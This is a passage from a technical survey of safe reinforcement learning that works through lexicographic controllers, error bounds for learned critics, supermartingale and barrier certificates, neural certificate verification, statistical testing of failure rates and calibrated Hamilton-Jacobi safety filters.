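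Together, the bounds require an amount of data proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴ and to the inverse square of the permitted error. At γ = 0.995, which Yang and colleagues also used, the first factor is 1.6 billion, and it must still be multiplied by the numbers of weights and layers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that M is hard to estimate and that such bounds may be loose for deep networks.

Neither theorem limits the constraint cost of the controller in use, which is a serious weakness. The safety bound applies to the policy from the first stage, but the designer would deploy the policy from the second, and the second bound limits only that policy's loss of reward.

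The proof also uses an average error over the data to bound the worst-case error over all states and actions, but coverage does not justify this step. Suppose a critic's Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, is 10 for one state-action pair in 10,000 and zero for the rest. The root-mean-square error is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. With M = 1, the proof would bound the worst-case error by 0.1, although the actual worst-case error is 10.

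The experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested the single-constraint version on 12 simulated robot tasks, with 250 test runs for each. They compared it with five other methods, including LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and performance, and FISOR, which imposes hard constraints. A cost below 1 means that the policy met its limit on average:

| Method | Reward, 5 speed-limit tasks | Cost, same tasks | Reward, 7 other tasks | Cost, same tasks |
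|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

All three methods met the average limit on every task. LexiSafe achieved the highest average reward by using more of the permitted cost, up to 92% of it on one task. It therefore had less room for error than the other two if the real plant differed from the simulation.

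The LexiSafe paper tests several constraints together in a driving simulator with limits on crashes and speeding. Its method met both limits whichever one had priority. A weighted-sum method did not produce a satisfactory policy at any crash weight tested, up to 5,000.

### A threshold tightened by a known error

Tightening the constraint is better justified when theory gives the size of the error. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that cannot observe the state directly, such as a robot with a noisy camera. The best policy may depend on everything the agent has seen. To make learning manageable, the paper treats the last l actions and the observations around them as if they were the state.

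This changes the expected cost of every policy. They assume that each new action and observation shrinks the influence of earlier history by at least a factor r below 1, and prove that the change is at most

Δ = 2r^l / (1 − γ)².

If the designer lowers the threshold by Δ, every policy that meets the lowered threshold in the simplified problem also meets the original limit. The lowered threshold applies to the policy's total cost from the start, so the policy cannot use the same allowance twice, as it could if the threshold were tested in each state.

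The price depends on how easy the constraint is to satisfy. If some policy's cost is below the original limit by a margin ξ greater than 2Δ, the best reward in the tightened problem falls short of the original optimum by at most

Δ + 2Δ / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2Δ)).

With γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and rewards of at most 1 per step, totals can reach 10. An error of Δ = 0.1 could lower the total by up to 2.6, and an error of 0.01 by up to 0.21. If r = 0.5, reaching these errors takes windows of 11 and 15 steps. Longer windows require much larger tables, because a table needs an entry for every possible history. With five observations and four actions, as in the paper's 7 × 7 grid, a window of 11 steps has about 10¹⁵ histories.

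The learning algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. After n rounds, both the average lost reward and the average violation are bounded by terms for the window error, the critics' estimation error and a remainder that shrinks like 1/√n. A lower threshold reduces the bound on violation but increases the bound on lost reward. The window error is known in advance if r is known, but the estimation error depends on how the critics learn.

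These guarantees apply to the average over all policies produced during training. If the limit is 10 and the policies alternate between costs of 8 and 12, the average violation is zero, although half of the policies break the limit. Zaccaria and colleagues state that their result does not guarantee the performance of the final policy, which is usually the one an engineer would install.

### Why ε is hard to measure

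The training loss compares the critic's estimates with targets computed partly from those same estimates, so an error shared by all of them mostly cancels out. With γ = 0.995, if every estimate is 10 too low, the targets are 9.95 too low, a difference of 0.05. The squared difference is 0.0025, which can easily be too small to detect given the randomness of the observed transitions.

Singh and Yee bound the value error ε using the Bellman error. If the Bellman error is at most β for every state and action, then ε ≤ β/(1 − γ). With the greedy bound, this gives a loss in value of at most 2β/(1 − γ)², or 80,000β at γ = 0.995. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 this way, the Bellman error must be at most 0.000125 everywhere. A low training loss does not establish this, because it is an average over sampled transitions.

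Even a perfect fit to true values at sampled states would not prevent errors at other states. In a demonstration by van Hasselt and colleagues, all ten actions had the same true value in any given state. They fitted a curve for each action to exact values at a few sampled states. The most flexible curves matched those samples but had larger errors between them than simpler curves did, and the highest of the ten estimates was too high almost everywhere. Training loss would have missed almost all of this error because it is measured only at the samples.

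Running the controller from a test set of states gives samples of Q^π for its own policy, but not of Q*, the cost of the best possible behaviour. As Singh and Yee note, computing ε exactly would require these optimal values, which the critic is supposed to estimate.

Test runs can estimate the typical error for Q^π, but not the largest error over all states. If a critic is badly wrong in one state out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 states will miss that state about 90% of the time. The controller may still reach it often, because a large underestimate there makes the actions that lead to it look safe.

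## Proving a bound without an exact value function

To show that a controller is safe, a designer needs an upper bound on its risk, and an inexact function can provide one. The function may overestimate the risk by a large, unknown amount, as long as it satisfies an inequality that compares its value at each state with its value at the next. Control engineers call such a function a certificate.

### The one-sided Bellman inequality

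Let π be the policy that the controller actually runs, including its thresholds and its fallback, and let V^π(s) be the expected total constraint cost of π from state s. Suppose that a function W is never negative and that in every state

W(s) ≥ E[ c + γ W(s′) ],

where c is the cost of the present step, s′ is the next state, and the expectation covers the possible outcomes of the action that π takes in s. Then W(s) is at least V^π(s) in every state.

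The proof applies the inequality repeatedly along a run:

W(s₀) ≥ E[c₀] + γ E[W(s₁)] ≥ E[c₀] + γ E[c₁] + γ² E[W(s₂)] ≥ …

After n steps, the right-hand side is the expected discounted cost of those steps plus γⁿ E[W(s_n)]. The last term is never negative, so W(s₀) is at least the expected discounted cost of the first n steps. This holds for every n, so W(s₀) is also at least the total expected discounted cost.

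If the condition were an equality, it would be the Bellman equation for π, and a bounded W would have to equal V^π. The inequality allows W to be higher than V^π but not lower, and the excess in each state must be at least γ times the expected excess in the next state.

The two-state machine that runs when cool and rests when hot has γ = 0.8 and a limit of 1 on its constraint cost. Suppose W is 1 for the cool state and 1.8 for the hot one. For a cool machine, the right-hand side is 0.8 × (1/4 × 1.8 + 3/4 × 1) = 0.96, which is below 1. For a hot machine, it is 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which equals W. The machine therefore meets its limit when it starts cool. The proof does not require the true costs, which are 0.83 for the cool state and 1.67 for the hot one.

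The lowest values of Q* fail the same test. They are 0 for the cool state and 1 for the hot one, and running a cool machine gives a right-hand side of 0.8 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.2, which is more than 0. They fail because they are the exact values for a machine that always rests, whereas the inequality uses the action the controller actually takes.

A trained critic will usually violate the inequality somewhere. If the right-hand side exceeds W by at most β in any state, adding β/(1 − γ) to W everywhere restores the inequality. With γ = 0.995 and β = 0.005, this raises the proved bound by 1. States where W exceeds the right-hand side do not increase this correction. β must bound the violation in every state, so an average training loss is not enough to determine it.

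### The probability of ever failing

The version for run risk has no discount factor. Suppose that W is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and satisfies

W(s) ≥ E[W(s′)]

in every other state. Then a run that starts in s reaches a failure state with probability at most W(s).

To see why, we can follow W along a run and freeze its value at the first failure. The expected next value never exceeds the present one. A random sequence with this property is a supermartingale, and the usual example is the fortune of a gambler who has no favourable bets. A gambler who starts with 4 pence and cannot borrow has at most a 4% chance of reaching 1 pound, because a higher chance would make the average fortune more than 4 pence. In the same way, the average of W after n steps is at most W(s₀). Every run that has failed by then contributes at least 1 to this average, and every other run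 contributes at least 0, so the proportion of failed runs is at most W(s₀).

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that the probability of a non-negative supermartingale ever reaching a level λ is at most its expected starting value divided by λ. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single time, but this result covers all times at once, so the bound does not grow with the length of the run.

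### A certificate for the ten rooms

Suppose the robot in the ten rooms moves fast in the first two rooms and slowly in the rest. Let W be 1 after a fall, 0 after a completed crossing, and otherwise as follows:

| Position | W | Expected W after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396 |
| Room 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02 |
| Rooms 3 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value never exceeds W, so the robot falls in at most 4% of runs. The true figure is 3.96%. This W adds 0.02 for each remaining fast move, which is the union bound in another form.

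If the robot also moved fast in room 3, the expected value there would be 0.02 and the inequality would fail. Adding 0.02 to W in the first three rooms would make the inequality hold again, but W would then start at 0.06, above the 5% limit. For a robot that moves fast in all ten rooms, the same counting proves a bound of 20%, while the true risk is 18.3%.

The designer can also use an upper bound on the probability of a fall instead of its exact value. If a fast move causes a fall with probability at most 0.025, the values 0.05, 0.025 and 0 satisfy the inequality, since 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0494, which is below 0.05. This proves that the robot meets the 5% limit.

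### Supermartingale and barrier certificates

Žikelić and colleagues use a certificate for reach-avoid tasks, in which a system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. If p is the required probability of success, a reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V with these properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
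- In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value is lower than V by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

For p = 95%, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 20 before the system can become unsafe. Dividing V by 20 gives the earlier scale, on which W starts at 0.05 or less and is at least 1 in a failure state. Because V is never negative, it cannot keep falling by the fixed amount ε on average, so with probability 1 the run reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 20.

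A designer who cares only about safety can leave out the target and set ε to 0. The result is a stochastic barrier function, an older certificate that Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas described in 2007. For a plant without random disturbances, a barrier certificate proves safety with certainty instead of giving a probability. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) defines it as a function that is above 0 in every unsafe state, is at most 0 in every starting state, and does not increase along a run. The function therefore stays at or below 0 throughout a run, so the run can never reach an unsafe state.

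### Training a certificate with counterexamples

A person can write down W for the ten rooms, but the state of a pendulum or an aircraft is continuous, and a neural network can replace the table. Žikelić and colleagues train the network in a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the network to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of states. The verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If it finds violations, it adds those states, called counterexamples, to the learner's set and training resumes. The loop ends when a certificate passes. If time runs out first, the program returns "Unknown".

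The learner may also adjust the policy. Žikelić and colleagues tested this on three systems with poorly trained policies. The loop failed on all three when they trained only the certificate, but when they also trained the policies, it proved success probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9% on two systems and failed on the third. This repair is awkward for a lexicographic controller, whose policy has no weights of its own. Changing its behaviour means changing the critics or the thresholds, and adjusted critics may no longer estimate any cost.

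A learned critic is still a natural first candidate, because it approximates the policy's exact value function, which satisfies the one-sided inequality with equality. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove a related result. If a policy completes a task with probability 1, then with a suitable reward, a constant minus its value function is a valid supermartingale certificate. They tested this on a slippery 20 × 20 maze with eight tasks and two policies per task, one that always succeeded and one that sometimes failed. The check accepted the certificate for every policy that always succeeded and rejected it for all the others. But they computed the value functions exactly and left neural approximations to future work, so the experiment does not show that a trained critic would pass.

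### Checking every state

No program can test infinitely many states one by one. One solution is to test the points of a grid and limit how much the condition can change between them. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Within a distance τ of a grid point, the two sides of the decrease condition can drift apart by at most τK, where

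K = L_V × ( L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1 ).

The term L_π + 1 appears because a change of state affects the next state both directly and through the action. If the expected value of V falls by more than τK at the grid point, it also falls everywhere nearby.

With L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, K is 40, so on a grid with τ = 0.001, V must decrease by more than 0.04 at each point. A point where V decreases by 0.03 fails, even if V decreases throughout its neighbourhood. The verifier can then try a finer grid.

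Interval propagation bounds a network's output over a whole cell of the grid. The program takes the range of inputs in the cell and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, then a unit that computes max(0, x − y) has an output between 0 and 2. The true range may be narrower, because the calculation doesn't account for relationships between x and y. If y always equals x − 1, for instance, the output is always 1. Splitting the cell into smaller ones tightens the bounds. Žikelić and colleagues use intervals to check the conditions on starting and unsafe states and to bound the average of V over random disturbances.

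Other verifiers use a solver that either finds a state that violates a condition or proves that none exists. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that such solvers scale poorly to deep networks because their complexity is exponential. Some solvers also work only to a numerical tolerance and may return states that do not violate the condition, which adds rounds of training.

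General-purpose neural network verifiers are another option. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying one of them to control. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest that compares the speed and scalability of these tools on standard hardware.

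### Proved probabilities and computing times

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three systems, each with two state variables, under a three-hour time limit. They proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum with random disturbances, and 90.4% for a task of steering between obstacles.

Higher probabilities are harder to prove because V must become steeper. For p = 99.9999%, it has to rise from 1 to 1,000,000 between the starting and unsafe states, which makes L_V enormous and requires a very fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. The decrease condition becomes

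log E[ exp(V(s′)) ] ≤ V(s) − ε,

where V now stands for the network's output. In one of their numerical examples for p = 99.99%, the logarithmic check works with a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants by giving each unit in the network its own weight.

On the pendulum, their implementation of the earlier check took an average of 721 seconds to prove a probability of 80% and could not reliably prove 90% within half an hour. With both improvements, they proved 99.9999% in 137 seconds. They proved the same probability on all four of their two-dimensional systems, taking an average of 42 to 175 seconds, depending on the system.

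Bounds were harder to prove for larger systems. Badings and colleagues proved a bound of 99.9999% for one three-dimensional system in 454 seconds. For a three-dimensional robot, they proved a bound of 99.99% in 400 seconds but could not reliably prove 99.9999%. For a four-dimensional system, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the check into the training. Their method divides the state space into cells, bounds the worst violation of each condition in every cell, and uses the sum of these violations as the training loss. When the loss reaches zero, the proof is complete. As training proceeds, the method splits cells with violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass comfortably. It applies to continuous-time systems, so the certificate must decrease on average at every instant.

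To measure how the cost grows, they proved a 95% success probability for versions of one system with different numbers of state variables:

| State variables | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables. Kong and colleagues also trained a controller and certificate together for a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move safely from near-hover to forward flight in gusty wind. The model has three state variables, and proving a success probability of at least 95% took 23 hours. Every simulated flight succeeded, so the true probability is probably well above 95%. A version of their method that tests random states instead of cells handled ten variables in under two minutes, but the certificate's conditions may fail in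 a small unknown region.

*Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses polynomials instead of neural networks. A polynomial is never negative if it can be written as a sum of squares, and an optimisation program can search for such a form. The method computes a separate polynomial for each number of steps remaining, one after another. This suits tasks of fixed length, where the same state may be dangerous early in a run and harmless near the end.

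For a three-dimensional aircraft model and 20 steps, a single polynomial of degree 4 gave a lower bound of 0% on the success probability, while separate polynomials of the same degree gave 40.6%. Separate polynomials of degree 20 raised the bound to 95.6% in 11 minutes. A single polynomial of degree 12 gave only 8.6%. An earlier method that computes all the polynomials together ran out of memory at degree 10.

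### Unknown dynamics, more dimensions and failed checks

All these calculations average over possible next states, so they need a model of the plant's dynamics. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the designer knows the equations of motion and the disturbance distribution. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* notes that most methods for training neural certificates alongside controllers assume full knowledge of the system. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's critics learn from recorded transitions, which do not provide such a model. Reliable bounds on the dynamics can be enough, as with the fall probability of at most 0.025. If the real plant lies outside those bounds, the proof does not apply.

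The growth in Kong and colleagues' computing times is an example of a general problem with dividing up the state space. Halving the spacing of a grid multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions and by 32 in five. Solvers don't need a grid, but they scale poorly to large networks, and a lexicographic controller contains several networks even before the designer adds a certificate.

A check can fail even when the controller is safe, because the grid may be too coarse or the candidate certificate may be poor. Badings and colleagues distinguish violations that a finer grid might remove from "hard violations", which prove that the candidate is not a certificate. Even a hard violation does not prove that the controller is unsafe. In the ten-room example, the values 0.045, 0.015 and 0 fail in room 2 because 0.02 is more than 0.015, but the robot's risk is still 3.96%.

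A certificate often exists even when the search fails to find one. In a finite problem, the function that gives the true probability of failure from each state is itself a certificate. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, barrier-like conditions with a discount factor are necessary for a reach-avoid guarantee. This supports the use of certificates, but it does not ensure that a network of a given size can represent one or that training will find it.

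### When the policy switches between critics

The grid check is harder to apply to a lexicographic controller because its policy may not be Lipschitz continuous. Žikelić et al. and Badings et al. both assume this continuity, which ensures that a small change of state causes only a small change of action. A lexicographic policy can jump between actions, in which case it has no finite Lipschitz constant L_π. For example, if the threshold is 10 and a constraint estimate rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the controller may switch from pushing the cart hard to the left to not pushing it at all.

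With a finite set of actions, the verifier can instead check each action separately. It bounds every critic over a cell and works out which actions the controller could take somewhere in that cell. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the bounds are as follows:

| Action | Constraint critic | Primary critic |
|---|---|---|
| Push left | 9.6 to 10.3 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| No push | 8.9 to 9.4 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Push right | 8.0 to 8.5 | 4.1 to 4.4 |

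The controller pushes left wherever doing so meets the threshold, and otherwise does not push. It never pushes right, because not pushing is always admissible and has a lower primary cost. The certificate's inequality must therefore hold throughout the cell for both pushing left and not pushing. For each fixed action, L_π is 0, so K falls to L_V × (L_f + 1). The same procedure must cover the fallback, where a constraint critic chooses the action.

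A separate certificate for each critic or mode of operation would not be enough. In each of the ten rooms, the plan to move fast once and slowly afterwards has a valid certificate, with a value of 0.02 before the fast move and 0 after it. But a controller that restarts this plan in every room follows a different policy, which none of these certificates covers.

There are two sound ways to combine them. The designer can find a single W that satisfies the inequality for every action the controller may take, so that switching does not weaken the bound. Alternatively, the designer can add the increase at each switch to the starting value. Mazouz and colleagues do something similar when they link the functions for successive steps, allowing a small violation at each link and subtracting the sum of these violations from the proved success probability. In the ten rooms, the value starts at 0.02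 and jumps from 0 to 0.02 at each of nine switches, which gives a bound of 20%. If the number of switches is unlimited, the sum may grow without limit.

With several constraints, each constraint cost needs its own certificate, and all the certificates must use the same combined policy. This requirement exposes the error in the quick-heating reactor. The controller opens the vent after quick heating, so the emissions certificate must be at least 1 in that state. It must therefore also be at least 1 at the start, so no certificate can prove the limit of 0.

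A certificate for the combined policy becomes invalid if a new threshold makes the controller take an action the verifier has not checked. The designer must then verify the policy again, which removes part of the benefit of changing thresholds without retraining.

For a single constraint, the rule that carries the remaining risk budget avoids this. Let Q̂ be the learned constraint critic, with outputs that are never negative, and suppose that for every state and every action

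Q̂(s, a) ≥ E[ c + γ min Q̂(s′, a′) ].

The budget rule then works with Q̂ in place of the exact Q*, because its proof requires only this inequality, not the full Bellman equation. The remaining budget is itself a certificate. If the starting budget is at least the lowest estimate in the first state, the expected discounted cost never exceeds that budget.

This check involves neither the threshold nor the primary critic, so it remains valid when the designer changes either. It also avoids jumps, because the minimum of finitely many continuous outputs is continuous. If the critic violates the inequality by at most β, adding β/(1 − γ) to all its outputs makes the inequality hold. The check still requires a model of the dynamics and, like the budget rule, covers only one constraint.

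## Testing and calibrating a learned controller on samples

Checking a certificate, which covers every state, requires a model of the plant, whereas testing requires only the plant or a simulator that behaves like it. The tester runs the whole controller, including its critics, thresholds and fallback, from randomly drawn states and counts the runs that violate a constraint. This count is valid even if the critics are inaccurate or the action rule is unsound. In the ten rooms, exact critics led to falls in 18.3% of runs, so about 18 of 100 test runs would include a fall.

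### Runs without a failure

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of runs. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100 and p = 2.95%, this probability is 5%, and a higher failure rate makes it lower. A tester who sees 100 successes can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 2.95%. In general, n runs without a failure support the bound

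p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

To support a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs 2,995 samples with no failures, because 2,995 is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is 0.05 or less. The 95% means that a controller whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

A test can also allow some failures. After k failures in n runs, the bound is the value of p that solves

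Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures. The numbers of runs needed at 95% confidence are:

| Failure rate to support | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose the number of runs and permitted failures in advance. Suppose a tester plans 59 runs with no failures allowed, but would add 34 more if one failed, to reach the 93 that allow one failure. A controller that fails 5% of the time passes this extended test with probability 7.5%.

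Choosing among several controllers causes a larger error. Suppose an engineer tests 20 threshold settings for 100 runs each and keeps one that had no failures. If all 20 settings have a failure rate of 2.95% and their tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no failures. The engineer can test the chosen setting on fresh runs, or allow each of the 20 tests only a 0.25% chance of error. The second option raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 2.95% to 5.8%.

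### Why runs count and time steps do not

These formulas assume independent observations. Runs are independent if the tester draws each starting state and each disturbance separately. Steps within a run are not independent, because a cart that is out of position at one step is usually still out of position at the next.

A hundred runs of 200 steps without a violation contain 20,000 clean steps. If the steps were independent, they would support an upper bound of 0.015% on the violation rate per step. But if 1% of starting states lead to a violation at every step, the true violation rate is 1%, about 67 times that bound, and there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 runs starts in one of these states.

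The cart-pole experiment of Giuseppi and Pietrabissa had 100 episodes, so it provides 100 independent observations, not 20,000. Even with no violations, the lowest upper bound it could support on the run risk is 2.95%. It could support a bound of 5% with at most one failed run. Under Lex(5), roughly 60 steps were out of position. The bound on the run risk is 4.7% if they all came from one run and about 68% if they came from 60 different runs.

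The experiment supports a time share much better. Each run has its own share of violating steps, between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent numbers in that range. If the true average is μ, the probability that n runs have an average of m or less, for m below μ, is at most

exp( −n [ m ln(m/μ) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − μ)) ] ).

For n = 100 and m = 0.3%, this falls to 5% at μ = 4.0%. For the pole's angle, with m = 0.6%, it falls to 5% at μ = 4.7%. The test therefore supports the 5% target for both constraints at 95% confidence, provided that every run lasted its full 200 steps and the target refers to the time share.

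### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

An engineer can use test runs to correct the value function inside a controller, as well as to test the finished controller. Much of the work on such corrections uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the states from which a controller can stay safe.

Let l(x) be a function that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failure states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value V(x) is the lowest value l reaches on a run from x when the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible. Failure is avoidable if V(x) is positive and unavoidable otherwise. A cart that is 5 metres from the end of its track and needs 3 metres to stop has a value of 2. If it needs 6 metres, its value is −1.

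This value depends on the worst moment of a run, whereas a constraint cost adds up violations. For a deterministic system with discrete steps, it satisfies

V(x) = min( l(x), max V(x′) ),

where the maximum is over the next states x′ that the controller can choose. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is a partial differential equation. Solving it on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five or six state variables. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation.

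A safety filter is a shield that uses V to supervise another controller, the nominal controller. It accepts the nominal action if the predicted next state has a value above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest safety value. This is in effect a lexicographic controller with one constraint. With an exact V and a deterministic system, a threshold of zero is enough, as it is for a single constraint cost with exact Q*, but a trained network can get the sign of V wrong.

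### Lin and Bansal's scenario method

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use simulated runs to find how far to shift the safety level. Their first method has six steps:

1. Choose a level δ, and let the candidate safe set S contain every state whose learned value is above δ.
2. Draw N states independently from S.
3. Simulate the learned safety policy from each state and record the lowest l along the run.
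4. Count the runs, k, whose lowest l is zero or negative.
5. Choose a small error probability β and solve the binomial formula above, with β in place of 0.05. Call the solution ε.
6. If ε is too large, raise δ and repeat.

Suppose five sampled states have these results:

| Learned value | Lowest l in simulation | In S at δ = 0 | In S at δ = 0.3 | In S at δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
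| 0.6 | 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | yes | no | no |

At δ = 0, two of the five runs fail. At δ = 0.3, one of three fails, and at δ = 0.4, neither of the remaining two fails. Raising δ also excludes the state with a learned value of 0.2, from which the policy was safe.

The method belongs to scenario optimisation, which replaces a requirement on infinitely many cases with the same requirement on a random sample, then bounds the probability that a new case violates it. When no run fails (k = 0), the formula becomes (1 − ε)^N = β. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶ to make the chance of an unrepresentative sample negligible. Even if the search over δ tries 1,000 levels chosen in advance, the total error probability is at most 10⁻¹³.

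A test of the method used three simulated cars that had to avoid one another, a problem with nine state variables. The test used 3,684,118 samples, just enough to establish 99.999% safety if none fails. The largest set without failures had a volume of 0.56. Accepting some failures lowered the guarantee to 99.974% but increased the volume to 0.81.

Shifting the level cannot fix a network that ranks states badly. Lin and Bansal therefore also retrained the network on simulated outcomes, giving 1,000 times more weight to errors that made a state look too safe. At a guaranteed safety of 99.99%, retraining increased the safe volume from 0.782 to 0.800 for the cars and from 0.334 to 0.366 for a landing rocket. For a rocket that also had to avoid forbidden zones, the original network had no verifiable safe set, but retraining produced one with a volume of 0.19.

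### The conformal version

Lin and Bansal's second method is based on conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. The user computes an error score for each item in a calibration set not used in training. Suppose there are 99 scores. If the new item is exchangeable with the calibration items, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score with probability at most 5%. This bound holds for any model and any error distribution.

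In this version, the score is the negative of the lowest l along a run. The result gives a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1 for the safe fraction of S. After 100 runs without a failure, the mean of this distribution is 99.0%, but its 5th percentile is 97.05%, so the failure bound is again 2.95%. An average coverage of 99% is therefore a weaker claim than 99% safety at high confidence.

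Lin and Bansal prove that the two methods give the same ε. The binomial bound is the better one to quote because it holds for whatever k the data give, whereas standard conformal theory fixes the rank of the score in advance.

The guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − β over the drawn sample, the learned policy fails from at most a fraction ε of S. The designer chooses the distribution that defines this fraction, and the runs have a fixed length in a simulator with known dynamics. Of the four meanings of a stated probability, this is closest to the unsafe-start probability. The guarantee does not bound the risk from any particular state, or the risk of a controller that mixes the learned policy with another one.

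### Calibrated filters in 2025

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrate the filter first and then test the whole controller. To calibrate the filter, they run it with a threshold of zero and take one random state from each of 10,000 runs, which keeps the states independent. From each state they simulate the learned safety policy and measure how much its value function overestimated safety. They subtract a high quantile of these errors from every later prediction. To test the resulting controller, they run it from fresh starting states and apply the same Beta distribution as Lin and Bansal.

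The method was tested on a car that had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. The nominal controller collided or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Five separately trained filters, calibrated to an error rate of 6%, reduced this to 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%, and a combination of all five reduced it to 4%.

The paper describes the combination as matching its best member, which failed in 2% of runs. The combination failed twice in 50 runs and the best member once, which is too small a difference to show that either is better, since the 95% upper bounds on their failure rates are 12.1% and 9.1%. The combination may also wrongly accept actions more often than a single filter, because it accepts the nominal action if any one of the five filters does. If each filter wrongly accepts a given action with probability 6%, the probability that at least one does could be as high as 30%. The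 first-stage calibration does not cover this rule, but the second-stage test does.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, improve the value function before calibrating it. Predictive control simulates many candidate sequences of actions and keeps the best. They use the outcomes as approximate safety values and train the network to fit both these values and the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Calibration with ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶ then verified these shares of the state space as safe:

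| System | State variables | Trained on the equation alone | With predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a parameter | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

For the vertical drone, the true safe share is 26.2%, so the method recovered nearly all of it.

A filter using the racing car's value function was also tested in 30 runs of 25 seconds, all starting in the verified set. The nominal controller crashed in every run without the filter and in none with it. Thirty runs without a failure support a failure rate of at most 9.5%. The calibrated figure of 0.1% does not apply here, because it covers one second under the learned safety policy alone, while these runs last 25 seconds and the filter blends that policy with the nominal controller.

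In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) use a filter that intervenes gradually. It lets the safety value fall, but more slowly as the system approaches the boundary. A parameter γ sets the permitted rate. The network takes γ as an input, so an operator can adjust how aggressive the filter is without retraining. They calibrated it on 3 million simulated runs of three cars and found that higher values of γ needed a larger shift δ for the same guarantee.

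In simulation, the uncalibrated network wrongly classed between 0.8% and 2.2% of starting states as safe, depending on γ. After the shift it made no such errors, but it wrongly classed 6.8% to 16% as unsafe. Kim and colleagues then drove three small robots for five minutes at each setting:

| γ | Collisions per minute | Collisions per minute inside the training region | Goals reached per minute |
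|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 |
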